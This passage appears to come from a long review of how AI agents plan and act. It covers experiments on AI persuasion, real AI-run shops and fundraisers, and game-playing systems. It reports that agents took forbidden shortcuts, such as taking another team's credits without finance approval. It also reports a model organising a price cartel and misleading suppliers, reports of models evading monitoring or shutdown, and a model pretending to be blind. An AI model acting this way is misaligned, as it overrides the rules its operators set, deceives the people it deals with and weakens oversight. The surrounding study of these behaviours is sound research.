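Online participants earned about £12 an hour, so ten minutes of a stranger's attention cost around £2, and the most effective persuader in the study raised only 21 pence from it. The researchers paid people to listen, whereas anyone seeking influence outside the study would first have to get people's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that exposure may matter more than skill. They also point out that the AI was competing with strangers, whereas people often take advice from friends, and that the chat program stopped everyone from pasting in prepared text, which a real fundraiser could do.

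The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a second donation decision, about four and a half months after the first. A campaign could still use an effect like this in the last week before an election, but building lasting support would require repeated conversations, and nobody yet knows whether their effects accumulate.

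The researchers told the AI to persuade people and told it how, so the study tested only its ability to do so, not whether a model would try to persuade people for its own purposes.

### Taking a shortcut without being asked

The most careful evidence on propensity comes from Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*. They gave ten models seven office-like computer tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a helpful shortcut that the prompt never mentioned. In one task, a team is running out of cloud-computing credits, and customers will soon notice. The agent can cut back services and ask for an extension. It can also use a tool in the workspace to move credits out of another team's budget, but the policy documents say this needs the finance department's approval. In other tasks, the shortcut is to use someone else's privileged account or to draw on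 a restricted reserve.

Each model attempted every task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs, or 210 per condition. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden | 4 |
| Forbidden, and someone is monitoring | 6 |
| Policy vague | 14 |
| Forbidden, and the stakes are critical | 4 |
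| Forbidden, stakes critical and in existential terms | 3 |
| Permitted | 17 |
| Permitted, but no use for the task | 1 |
| Forbidden, and the official route is blocked | 37 |

(Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report most of these as differences in percentage points, from which the counts follow.)

Whether agents took the shortcut depended on whether it worked and whether any other method did. Dramatic language about the stakes made no difference. In the two conditions where the shortcut was permitted, agents took it 17 times when it helped and once when it did not, which suggests that usefulness has an effect of its own. These 18 of the 86 cases broke no rule, so the headline rate overstates misconduct a little.

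Even when the official route was blocked, more than four in five runs ended without the model taking the shortcut. In matched runs of the budget task, two models tried the approved measures and were still 500 credits short. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and stopped. GLM-5.1 took the credits from the other team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the books later. The most common pattern among the shortcuts was to try the official procedure first, as GLM-5.1 did.

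Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. In a small follow-up on the three tasks with the most shortcuts, the Gemini models took shortcuts in 13 of 18 runs when the route was blocked. This fell to 4 of 18 when the agent was reminded of the policy, and also to 4 of 18 when it had an approved way to report that it was stuck.

Opus 4.6 is the same model that organised a price cartel and misled suppliers in Vending-Bench, where it was told to maximise a number by any means. In the other test, it had written rules and an employer with a limited request. It could draw on the same steps in both. Predicting how a model will use its knowledge of business therefore requires knowing what its instructions leave open, and a single "power-seeking" score would hide most of this.

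Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are short and have no lasting institutions or consequences. An agent that borrows another team's credits to finish an assigned job has found a useful means to one end, but this is far from showing that agents with many different goals would all tend to gather resources. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, a 2025 paper by Yufei He and colleagues, comes closer to that question by testing whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues class its test as a mixture of capability and propensity, and as narrower and less realistic than theirs, so it is hard to tell whether a high score would reflect an inclination or a response to how the scenario was written.

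### Clever Hans and the blind customer

*Lessons from a Chimp* discusses that worry. In the 1960s and 1970s, several teams believed they had taught sign language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and researchers took this as a sign of real grammar. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded and counted every exchange with his own chimp, Nim, and found that the trainers had been cueing the signs without realising it, as the owner of the horse Clever Hans had once cued its answers to arithmetic problems. Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of goals that people do not want. They say that many claims rest on anecdotes, studies often lack hypotheses and control conditions, the theory behind them is vague, and researchers describe what models "want" or "understand" without good grounds.

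In 2023, a widely repeated story held that GPT-4 had hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out programs, and had pretended to be blind. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the idea of hiring came from a researcher, who suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing because the model could not use the web. The lie may have been the model's own, but the transcript is not public, so outsiders cannot check what hints preceded it.

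Several studies report that models sometimes evade monitoring or shutdown, and in at least one well-known case later analysis traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions. Summerfield and colleagues argue that such behaviour often looks menacing because of the story used in the test. A model told to recommend dessert A, but given information that dessert B is better, may waver between them, and nobody would find that alarming. They compare a language model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without being inclined to crime.

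They list reasons why models might well come to scheme. One, which is close to the claim that text supplies planning steps, is that humans deceive each other and scheme for money and power all the time, the training data describes how they do it, and models can probably copy and generalise these strategies as they do others.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that anecdotes are not enough, even when the worst case is very bad. A single odd episode may be an accident, just as a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out may simply have seen it wrong, and only repeated trials can tell. They also address the possible objection that a capability only has to exist for there to be a risk. They answer that capability without propensity is a lower-order risk, "because if models are fully compliant, you can tell them what to do."

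The second answer is right about models escaping human control, but it does not help much here, because whoever gives the orders can supply the motive. A cartel's customers pay the same high price whether the agent devised the plan because of its own tendencies or because its owner told it to do whatever it takes.

Newer experiments meet many of the criticisms. *Instrumental Choices* has matched conditions and counts outcomes from the state of the computer, without relying on what the model writes about its reasons. The persuasion study had control groups and a published analysis plan, perhaps because Summerfield and Hackenburg worked on both it and the critique. Andon Labs's Vending-Bench Arena reports are weaker by this standard because they are blog posts that consist largely of striking episodes from a few games.

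### What a simulated market leaves out

The Arena's market is very favourable to price-fixing. It has three sellers on one street who have one another's email addresses, so only three pairs have to trust each other. With 30 sellers there would be 435 pairs, and newcomers could open next door whenever prices rose.

The agent also faces no legal penalties in the simulation, such as fines for fixing prices or lawsuits over unpaid goods, so the worst that can happen is a lower balance. Real shops have a reason to be honest because they depend on people coming back, but an agent that knows its business will stop after twelve months has nothing to lose by cheating a supplier in the last month.

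The simulations also leave out opportunities. An agent with one vending machine cannot hire staff, take out a loan or buy a competitor, which are among the most important ways people gain power. So the scores could overstate or understate what an agent could do in the real world.

The wording and setup of a scenario can also suggest what to do. "Whatever it takes" is a phrase from stories about ruthless businesspeople, and a model that has learned to continue text may respond with the behaviour that usually follows it. Giving an agent an email channel to its rivals is a hint that it should write to them. Such a test shows that the model has a certain step available and can carry it out, but it makes the step much easier to find than it would be in ordinary work.

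Models may also recognise that a test is simulated, as Manthorpe reports Opus 4.6 did. *Instrumental Choices* used more realistic settings, and a search of its transcripts found clear remarks about being in a test in only 11 of 1,680 runs, although a model could suspect a test without writing so. If an agent treats the vending business as a game, lying to a simulated supplier is no worse than bluffing at poker. Anthropic described Opus 5 on its release as the least deceptive of its recent models, but a few days later Andon Labs reported that it had broken agreements. In response to those who attribute this difference to the game setting, Petersson told TechFeed that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that models can reliably tell a benchmark from a real business.

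## Language-model agents running real shops and fundraisers

In Vending-Bench, the customers, suppliers and rivals are all programs. Since 2025, a few organisations have also let language-model agents deal with real people and spend real money. These cases are poorly controlled, but the agents try steps such as "hire help" with people who can turn up late, refuse, or play tricks.

### Project Vend

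In the first half of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for paying. According to Willison (2025), the agent's instructions said that it owned a vending machine, had to make a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace chat program. It could also send emails to ask for physical help or to order from wholesalers. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler without Claudius knowing.

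Anthropic reports that Claudius found suppliers quickly but lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. When employees wanted tungsten cubes, it quoted prices without looking up the cost and sold cubes for less than it had paid. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. It also gave discounts to almost anyone who pushed for one. An employee pointed out that a 25 percent staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

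In that last case, the agent could state the right plan but did not keep to it. Anthropic blamed missing tools and poor memory, and also suggested that training to be helpful had made the model too ready to say yes.

According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the business did much better in the second phase, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. But Anthropic and Andon Labs had changed several things along the way:

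- the model, first to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5;
- the tools, which now showed what each item had cost, kept records of customers and suppliers, and let Claudius collect payment before ordering;
- the instructions, which made Claudius check prices and delivery times before it answered a request;
- the organisation, which gained an agent called Seymour Cash as chief executive and another agent to design and sell branded goods.

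Many customers had also grown tired of haggling. Nobody tested these changes separately, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of them. Anthropic thinks the compulsory checks were among the most useful, and compares them to the procedures that help human employees avoid common mistakes. The chief executive was less useful. It cut discounts by about 80 percent, but it tripled refunds, doubled store credits, and approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

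In this phase Claudius also tried to hire someone. An employee reported that people were taking items without paying. Claudius first proposed to message the thieves, although nobody knew who they were. It then asked the employee to become its security officer and offered $10 an hour. A colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to employ anyone and that $10 was well below California's minimum wage. Claudius backed down and said the chief executive would have to approve it anyway.

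Claudius thought of hiring a guard without being prompted, as many shopkeepers would. But the step required the power to employ people, which the agent did not have, and it ignored the law when estimating the cost. It also seems not to have considered whether a guard was worth having. If each stolen drink had cost the shop $1, a guard paid $10 an hour would have had to prevent ten thefts an hour to cover the wage.

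The agents were just as quick to accept other people's bad ideas. An engineer proposed a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a fixed price. Seymour Cash looked up wholesalers and drafted terms for 400 pounds before another employee explained that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Claudius also believed an employee's unsupported claim about votes in a poll on what to name the chief executive. It then announced that a member of staff had been elected to the job itself, and the people running the project had to reinstate Seymour Cash. These office pranks are weak evidence of how the agents would handle honest customers, but anyone competing with such an agent would have a reason to try the same thing.

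Throughout the second phase, people still had to deliver goods and fill shelves. They also had to check every purchase, because Claudius could not pay by itself.

### Andon Market

Andon Labs moved on to a street shop in April 2026. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access. The company told Luna to open a store and make a profit, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Luna works through email, a phone line and security cameras.

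The instruction, as Stan reports it, doesn't mention staff. Andon Labs wrote in its launch post, quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*, that the shop has human workers "because Luna knew that she needed them". This is weak evidence that Luna would hire people unprompted in other situations, since a program with no body could hardly run a street shop without them, and Andon Labs has said it wants to show that AI can hire and manage people.

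Luna hired staff much as a human manager would. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), it advertised on the recruitment site Indeed and held about 20 video interviews of 5 to 15 minutes with its camera off. It rejected computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience. It did not always tell applicants that it was an AI, but it did when one remarked that she could not see its face. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers. According to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, Luna also hired painters it found on Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review. It applied for credit too, though bzh.life doesn't say whether a lender agreed.

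Andon Labs is the legal employer. It guarantees the workers' pay, and its staff handle personnel matters, such as arranging pay when Luna cancels a shift. The company also signed the lease and obtained the permits. This fits the earlier argument that institutions shorten such steps but decide who may take them. Luna could use the labour market because Andon Labs could lawfully employ people.

Luna did worse once the workers had started. It ordered far too many kinds of scented candle and at first understaffed the busy weekend shifts, which it corrected after discussions with the team. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article that draws on the *New York Times*, reports that scheduling mistakes closed the shop for several days. Luna also ordered 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet, and they ended up on sale in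 the shop. Some other reports are less certain. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry with an AI-written summary in a database of AI incidents, reports that Luna tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of a system error. The magazine *Success* reports that Luna set women's pay $2 an hour below a male worker's.

### The employee who was late 17 times

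In August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired an employee. To the company's knowledge, this was the first time an AI manager had done so. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts.

Luna wrote a staff handbook six days before hiring anyone. According to TechFeed, the handbook called for a formal warning after three unannounced late arrivals within 30 days, and dismissal if more followed. Luna then lost track of the handbook and recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals, although Stan reports that it issued warnings and arranged extra training. Months later, Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended parting ways, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

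In its blog post, quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon Labs calls the dismissal a single event and "admittedly one where we had to remind her to act". Petersson thought a human manager would have acted much sooner.

In terms of options, Luna had defined when the step "dismiss" could start, but it wasn't checking for that condition, which held long before Luna used the step. A reminder fixed this case but not the general pattern. In July, when Luna was running on the newer Claude Fable 5, an employee announced a half-hour delay and then opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna logged it as no issue.

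Stan names Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model that made the decision to dismiss, while TechFeed names Opus 4.8. Andon Labs replaces the model as better ones come out, so no single model produced the shop's whole record.

### The shop's accounts

By mid-September 2026, the shop had a little over $60,000 of its $100,000 left. *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), a report by the German trade site etailment, puts revenue for the first five months at about $20,000 and the cost of running the AI at about the same. Revenue averaged roughly $130 a day, while Luna had estimated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even. High prices may partly explain the shortfall. Luna charged $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25.

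The published figures also don't quite add up. The shop took in $20,000 and its balance fell by $40,000, so it should have spent about $60,000. Five months' rent is $37,500, and two full-time workers at $22 an hour, the lowest wage Spider's Web gives, would cost roughly another $37,000. The AI bill brings the total to about $95,000, before any stock or painting. Either the reports are imprecise or Andon Labs paid some of these costs outside Luna's budget, in which case the shop is losing more money than its balance shows.

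Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter who found no other customers there on a sunny weekday afternoon. He had to order his drink by telephone from Luna, the store's AI, which misheard the drink's name. A clerk told another reporter that it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. The clerk sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back to avoid leaving the shop floor unattended. He still called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off.

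Both Andon Labs and the journalists covering its shop had reasons to shape the story. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing the company. In September, Andon Labs started offering other businesses the software it uses for its own. But its founders told the Observer (*Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*) that they don't plan a chain of AI-run shops and want to measure how much autonomy an AI can responsibly have. Journalists are more likely to write about oddities, such as the 1,000 toilet-seat covers, than about deliveries that arrive on time.

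### A café without food

Andon Labs repeated the experiment with a café in Stockholm in spring 2026. Its agent, Mona, also recruited staff. According to Fortune, it posted the jobs, screened applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers on its own.

Mona understood the kitchen less well. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs on the first week's orders, which included 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. To stop fresh tomatoes from spoiling, it bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned ones for the sandwiches. Both ideas make sense to someone who has read about cooking but doesn't know what is in the kitchen.

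PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) was favourable, but it came out only weeks after the opening. By November the café was still losing money, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese news report. Over the summer Mona, the AI running the café, had noticed that unsold pastries were going to waste and stopped ordering pastries and fresh food altogether. The only food left was a chocolate ball in a plastic wrapper. A barista described groups of office workers and families coming in at lunchtime, finding nothing to eat and leaving. By November the café had switched to a newer OpenAI model, but it still wasn't ordering pastries or fresh food.

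Mona carried out the familiar step "cut waste" completely but got its effect on sales wrong. This is the kind of mistake to expect from a planner whose model of a step covers the intended result and little else.

### Agents that raised money for charity

The AI Village is a project by the group AI Digest in which several agents, each with its own computer, work together in public. According to *My pitch for the AI Village*, the agents' first goal, in spring 2025, was to "choose a charity and raise as much money for it as you can". The first agents were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and GPT-4o, and AI Digest replaced three of them with newer models during the fundraiser. The agents ran for about two hours a day over 30 days, and the public could talk to them in a group chat.

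The agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International, which provides vitamin A supplements, and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. The target was $7,000. In *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, an appeal on the last day, the agents listed 17 supporters for the first charity and 9 for the second, so the average supporter gave about $76.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. Tekofsky writes in *Season 1 Recap* that it set up the first donation page, ran a Twitter account, sent out a press release and answered questions from the public. The other agents spent much of their time on documents and progress trackers until the organisers urged them to do something else. Reddit suspended o1 for being a bot, and the Claude models refused to tick boxes stating that they were not robots. Several agents also kept typing email subjects into the address field, according to a machine-written summary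 by AI Digest.

Without being asked, Claude 3.7 Sonnet also decided to thank donors, because people who are thanked tend to give again. This was a good step, but after writing the whole email, the agent made up an address to send it to, and a person had to tell it the address was not real.

AI Digest repeated the fundraiser in 2026 with much stronger models, this time for Doctors Without Borders, and the agents raised $510. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, explains that most of the money in 2025 had come from people who were watching the agents, and that fewer people watched the second time. The public could no longer join the chat to help, and an AI-run fundraiser was no longer a novelty. The agents did more impressive work than before, including several websites and a promotional video. They knew that a campaign needs publicity, but they did most of their promotion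 on sites for other AI agents, which had no money to give. On one small blogging site, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

The drop from $1,984 to $510 suggests that the earlier total came largely from public curiosity, which an agent cannot count on a second time. The drop is almost no evidence of how good the models were.

### Thinking of a step and carrying it out

The table lists the main steps in these cases. "Prompted" means people had asked for that step or for something that obviously required it.

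| Case | Step | Prompted? | How the agent carried it out | Where it failed | Who repaired it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one | Sell at a profit | Yes | Found suppliers and set prices | Sold below cost and gave discounts to anyone who pressed | Anthropic and Andon Labs, with new tools and instructions |
| Project Vend, phase two | Hire a guard | No, it followed a report of theft | Offered an employee $10 an hour | No authority, illegal wage | Another employee |
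| Project Vend, phase two | Fix a price in advance | Yes, by a customer | Looked up wholesalers and drafted terms | Contract was illegal | Another employee |
| Andon Market | Hire staff | Indirectly | Advertised, interviewed and chose | Hiring worked, but later schedules left gaps | Workers and Andon Labs |
| Andon Market | Stock the shop | Yes | Ordered online and set prices | Too many candles, high prices, few sales | Nobody by September 2026 |
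| Andon Market | Dismiss a worker | Yes, by Andon Labs | Found its old rule and recommended dismissal | Had forgotten the rule for months | Andon Labs |
| Andon Café | Cut waste | Apparently not | Stopped ordering fresh food | Customers left | Nobody by November 2026 |
| AI Village 2025 | Run a fundraiser | Yes | Donation page, Twitter, press release | Email, file sharing, bans on bots | Organisers and chat visitors |
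| AI Village 2025 | Thank donors | No | Wrote an email | Invented the address | A person watching |
| AI Village 2026 | Publicise the campaign | Indirectly | Websites, a video, mass posting | Mostly reached other AI agents | Nobody |

Every step in the table has an ordinary name, and the agents usually thought of the step quickly. But in every case people had already chosen the kind of business or the goal, so the agents never had to work out how to make money in the first place.

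The agents found it much harder to judge whether a step was worth taking. The guard, the empty food counter and the posts to other agents were all familiar steps taken in the wrong situation. Knowing the names of more steps would not have prevented these bad choices. The agents needed to predict better what each step would do in their particular shop or campaign, which nobody could have learned from a book.

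The agents seem to have done better at some steps partly because those steps had a clear end. Luna did well at recruiting workers and commissioning painters, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at setting up a donation page. These steps finish within days, consist mostly of writing and talking, and have an obvious sign of success. Keeping prices above cost, filling shifts and enforcing attendance never finish, and they require the agent to notice things over months without being asked. "Hire help" ends when somebody accepts the job, but the employer then has to manage that person, and Luna failed at managing.

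Ten steps from four projects are too few to establish this as a rule. Andon Labs helped run three of the projects, and most of the agents were versions of Claude. The customers in Anthropic's office were trying to fool the agent, and the donors in the AI Village were partly paying for entertainment. People stepped in when something went badly wrong, so nobody knows how much worse the results would otherwise have been, or whether the agents would have recovered. It is also hard to tell who decided what. When someone on the forum Hacker News asked for logs that separated human decisions from Luna's, Luna replied in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business* that it made dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and took problems such as broken tools to the "Board", meaning the people at Andon Labs.

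Some of the failures look easy to fix. Andon Labs got Luna to apply its attendance rule by telling it to look for the rule, and a program could send the same message every Monday. Anthropic's compulsory price checks worked in a similar way. A weekly reminder would not have included what people in Cow Hollow want to buy, but Luna could have learned that from the shop's five months of sales figures.

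## Strategies found by game systems trained without human play

Researchers can use board games to test whether an agent that never learned from people finds better strategies than one that did, because a computer can play millions of games and the rules always determine who won. The same test isn't possible in business, since nobody can run a million shops to find out whether an agent that had never read about business would invent something better than hiring help. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers built strong players both with and without human games to learn from. These systems are old by AI standards, but they still give the cleanest evidence on how much human examples help a learner and how much they limit it.

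### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. The part of AlphaGo that suggested promising moves first learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved by playing against itself, which is called self-play.

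AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, never saw a human game. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a program that starts with random moves and then repeats a cycle:

1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, and it picks a move according to how often the search returned to it.
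2. Training adjusts the program's neural network to predict the moves that the search favoured and the eventual winner.
3. The better network guides the search in the next games, so the search gets stronger too.

After three days and 4.9 million games, Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. A person who played three games a day would need about 4,500 years to play 4.9 million games.

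The 100–0 result is poor evidence about the effect of human examples, because the programs also differed in other ways. Zero's network had a newer design, and in separate tests two of the design changes each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning three games in four. AlphaGo Master is a better comparison because it had the same network design and learning method as Zero. Unlike Zero, it started from human games and kept some hand-designed features. A larger version of Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89 games to 11.

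| Program | Started from human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days (2017) | No | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee, but AlphaGo Master, which also started from human games, was already 1,119 points above Lee. Only the remaining 327 points could reflect the human starting point, and Master's hand-designed features may account for some of them.

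Silver and colleagues also trained a network of Zero's design only to predict human experts' moves. It predicted them better than Zero's network did and played better at first, but Zero overtook it within 24 hours. Human examples gave such a short head start in Go because Zero could practice so quickly. At 0.4 seconds a move, a game of 200 moves takes 80 seconds.

Silver and colleagues warn that human expert data may limit the systems that learn from it, and Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe Zero as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". This limit seems to apply to programs that only imitate, since a program that starts by imitating and then practises against a reliable score can get well past it. Master, for example, learned from human games first and still beat the strongest professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017.

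### Old openings, new openings and move 37

Go players have names for hundreds of standard corner sequences, called *joseki*. AlphaGo Zero found common human joseki during its training, but its preferences changed over time. After ten hours it favoured a weak corner move. At 47 hours it most often played the 3-3 invasion, a move common among professionals in which a player enters the opponent's corner at the point three lines from each edge. It later switched to a previously unknown variation. It was slow to understand ladders, which are long chases across the board that human beginners learn early.

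DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and other games by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) still found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and what its network represented. This counts in favour of having language models inherit human concepts as planning steps. If a program arrives at many of the same concepts without human teaching, people probably chose them because they suit the game.

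Zero's new corner sequence is a recombination of familiar kinds of move in a new order. Zero also stopped playing the professionals' version, which is a revaluation. People revalue openings too, though often on someone's authority. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes how one opening move with a respectable record disappeared from professional play soon after the great player Go Seigen criticised it in 1996. Zero had no authorities to follow and judged moves by whether they led to wins.

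The most famous surprise came from the older AlphaGo, on move 37 of its second game against Lee. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play that move. Go players already knew this type of move as a shoulder hit but usually played it closer to the edge, so AlphaGo judged a known step differently from human players. Although it had trained on human games, AlphaGo could choose a move that its own model of human play rated very unlikely, because it could look ahead and had practised against itself. A planner that considered only the most likely human moves might never have examined it.

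*How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that the world number one, Ke Jie, said "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go" after losing 3–0 to Master in 2017. The historical record suggests a smaller gap between human play and the programs' play. Across 300 years of games, human moves increasingly matched the choices of a program similar to Zero, and the match rate rose steeply after 2017, when such programs became public. Beheim examined more than 118,000 professional games since 1600 and found that AI had caused only a "modest, short-lived disruption" in openings. But he mainly measured the first two moves, so his analysis would not detect a new way of playing out a corner.

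Human players learned from these systems. *Computers and chess masters* describes research in which the quality of professionals' decisions rose by about two percentage points within two years of the release of a free program of this kind. Korean players who had no access to such programs during their army service did not improve significantly.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for unnamed ideas directly, inside AlphaZero's network, and then tried to teach them to people. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge and represented it as a list of weights, v, on the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose in a position with lines that its search considered and rejected. They then solved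 this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activity after t moves of the chosen line and of a rejected line. The condition requires the concept to be at least as present in the chosen line as in the rejected one at every step. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in v, and keeping it small favours concepts that involve only a few parts of the network.

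Many such lists of weights would mean nothing to a chess player, or would describe something players already know, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. They kept a concept only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. They also required that another program that lacked the concept get better at positions that involve it after studying examples. For each concept that passed, they collected chess puzzles whose solutions depend on it.

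The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of four of the world's leading grandmasters, including former and current world champions. They solved puzzles unaided, studied AlphaZero's solutions to other puzzles with no verbal explanation of the concepts, and then solved a new set. All four did better on the last set than on the first, by 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points, although at least one concept did not get across.

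Each grandmaster saw only 36 to 48 puzzles, or roughly 12 to 16 in each phase. A gain of 6 percentage points means solving one more puzzle, and a gain of 42 means solving about five more. If the lesson did nothing and each grandmaster was equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would improve one time in 16. The grandmasters may also have improved partly because they got used to this kind of puzzle. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for any particular concept.

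It is also unclear whether the concepts were steps that people had no name for. In one example, White has a strong attack against the black king, and most players would continue it. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep an advantage. Schut and colleagues say that such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying, and describe this one roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. Chess players could already have described that plan, but they lacked the judgement that it was right in this position.

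Schut and colleagues also report that the concepts often combine known chess ideas in ways that depart from traditional principles. They count new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge as superhuman knowledge, so their search was not designed to separate new combinations of known ideas from steps that have no name. Their filter compares patterns in a network's activity, which cannot show whether English has a word for a concept. The experiment supports the narrower claim that experts can learn at least some machine strategies from a few examples. If that holds in other fields, people may be able to learn a machine's strategy soon after seeing it used.

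### Diplomacy and the value of shared conventions

The board game Diplomacy is closer to a struggle for power than Go or chess, which have two players with opposed interests. Seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and whoever controls 18 of them wins. Players write down their orders and reveal them at the same time. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) points out that the designer made it impossible to win without help, so players have to form alliances, although only one can win. The systems below mostly played the "no-press" version, in which players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

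If nobody wins outright, a player's score is the square of the number of centres it holds, divided by the sum of all players' squares. A player with 10 centres facing three others with 8 each would score 100/292, or about 34 percent. When all seven play equally well, each averages about 14.3 percent.

Earlier programs for the board game Diplomacy learned from people. DipNet, described in *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019), trained on more than 150,000 human games. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced DORA, an agent that used none. The discovery problem is severe in Diplomacy because a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders in a turn. In one position from the 2021 paper, exactly two combinations break the opponent's defence, and a random choice would find one about once in a million tries. DORA instead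 took combinations that already looked good, changed the orders of a few neighbouring units, and kept the changes that helped. This worked much better than trying random combinations.

In a two-player version of the game, DORA beat leading human players, averaging 87 percent over 26 games, or 78 percent after an adjustment for luck. In the full game, the results depended on the other players. One DORA among six copies of SearchBot, a program that had learned from human games, scored 11 percent, somewhat below an equal share. One SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1 percent. Two versions of DORA trained the same way from different random starting points also did badly when they played together, scoring about 3 and 8 percent.

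This happens because players can cooperate in many ways that work. Suppose Austria and Italy both want to take a province from Turkey. One has to move in while the other orders its unit to support that exact move. Either country can take either role, but if both move or both support, the attack fails. A group that always plays together settles on one arrangement, and a newcomer used to the other will give the wrong order. If two strangers had to match on ten such choices, each with two equally good options, they would match on all ten by luck about once in a thousand games. This problem doesn't arise in two-player games with opposed interests, because a player that has found a balanced strategy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

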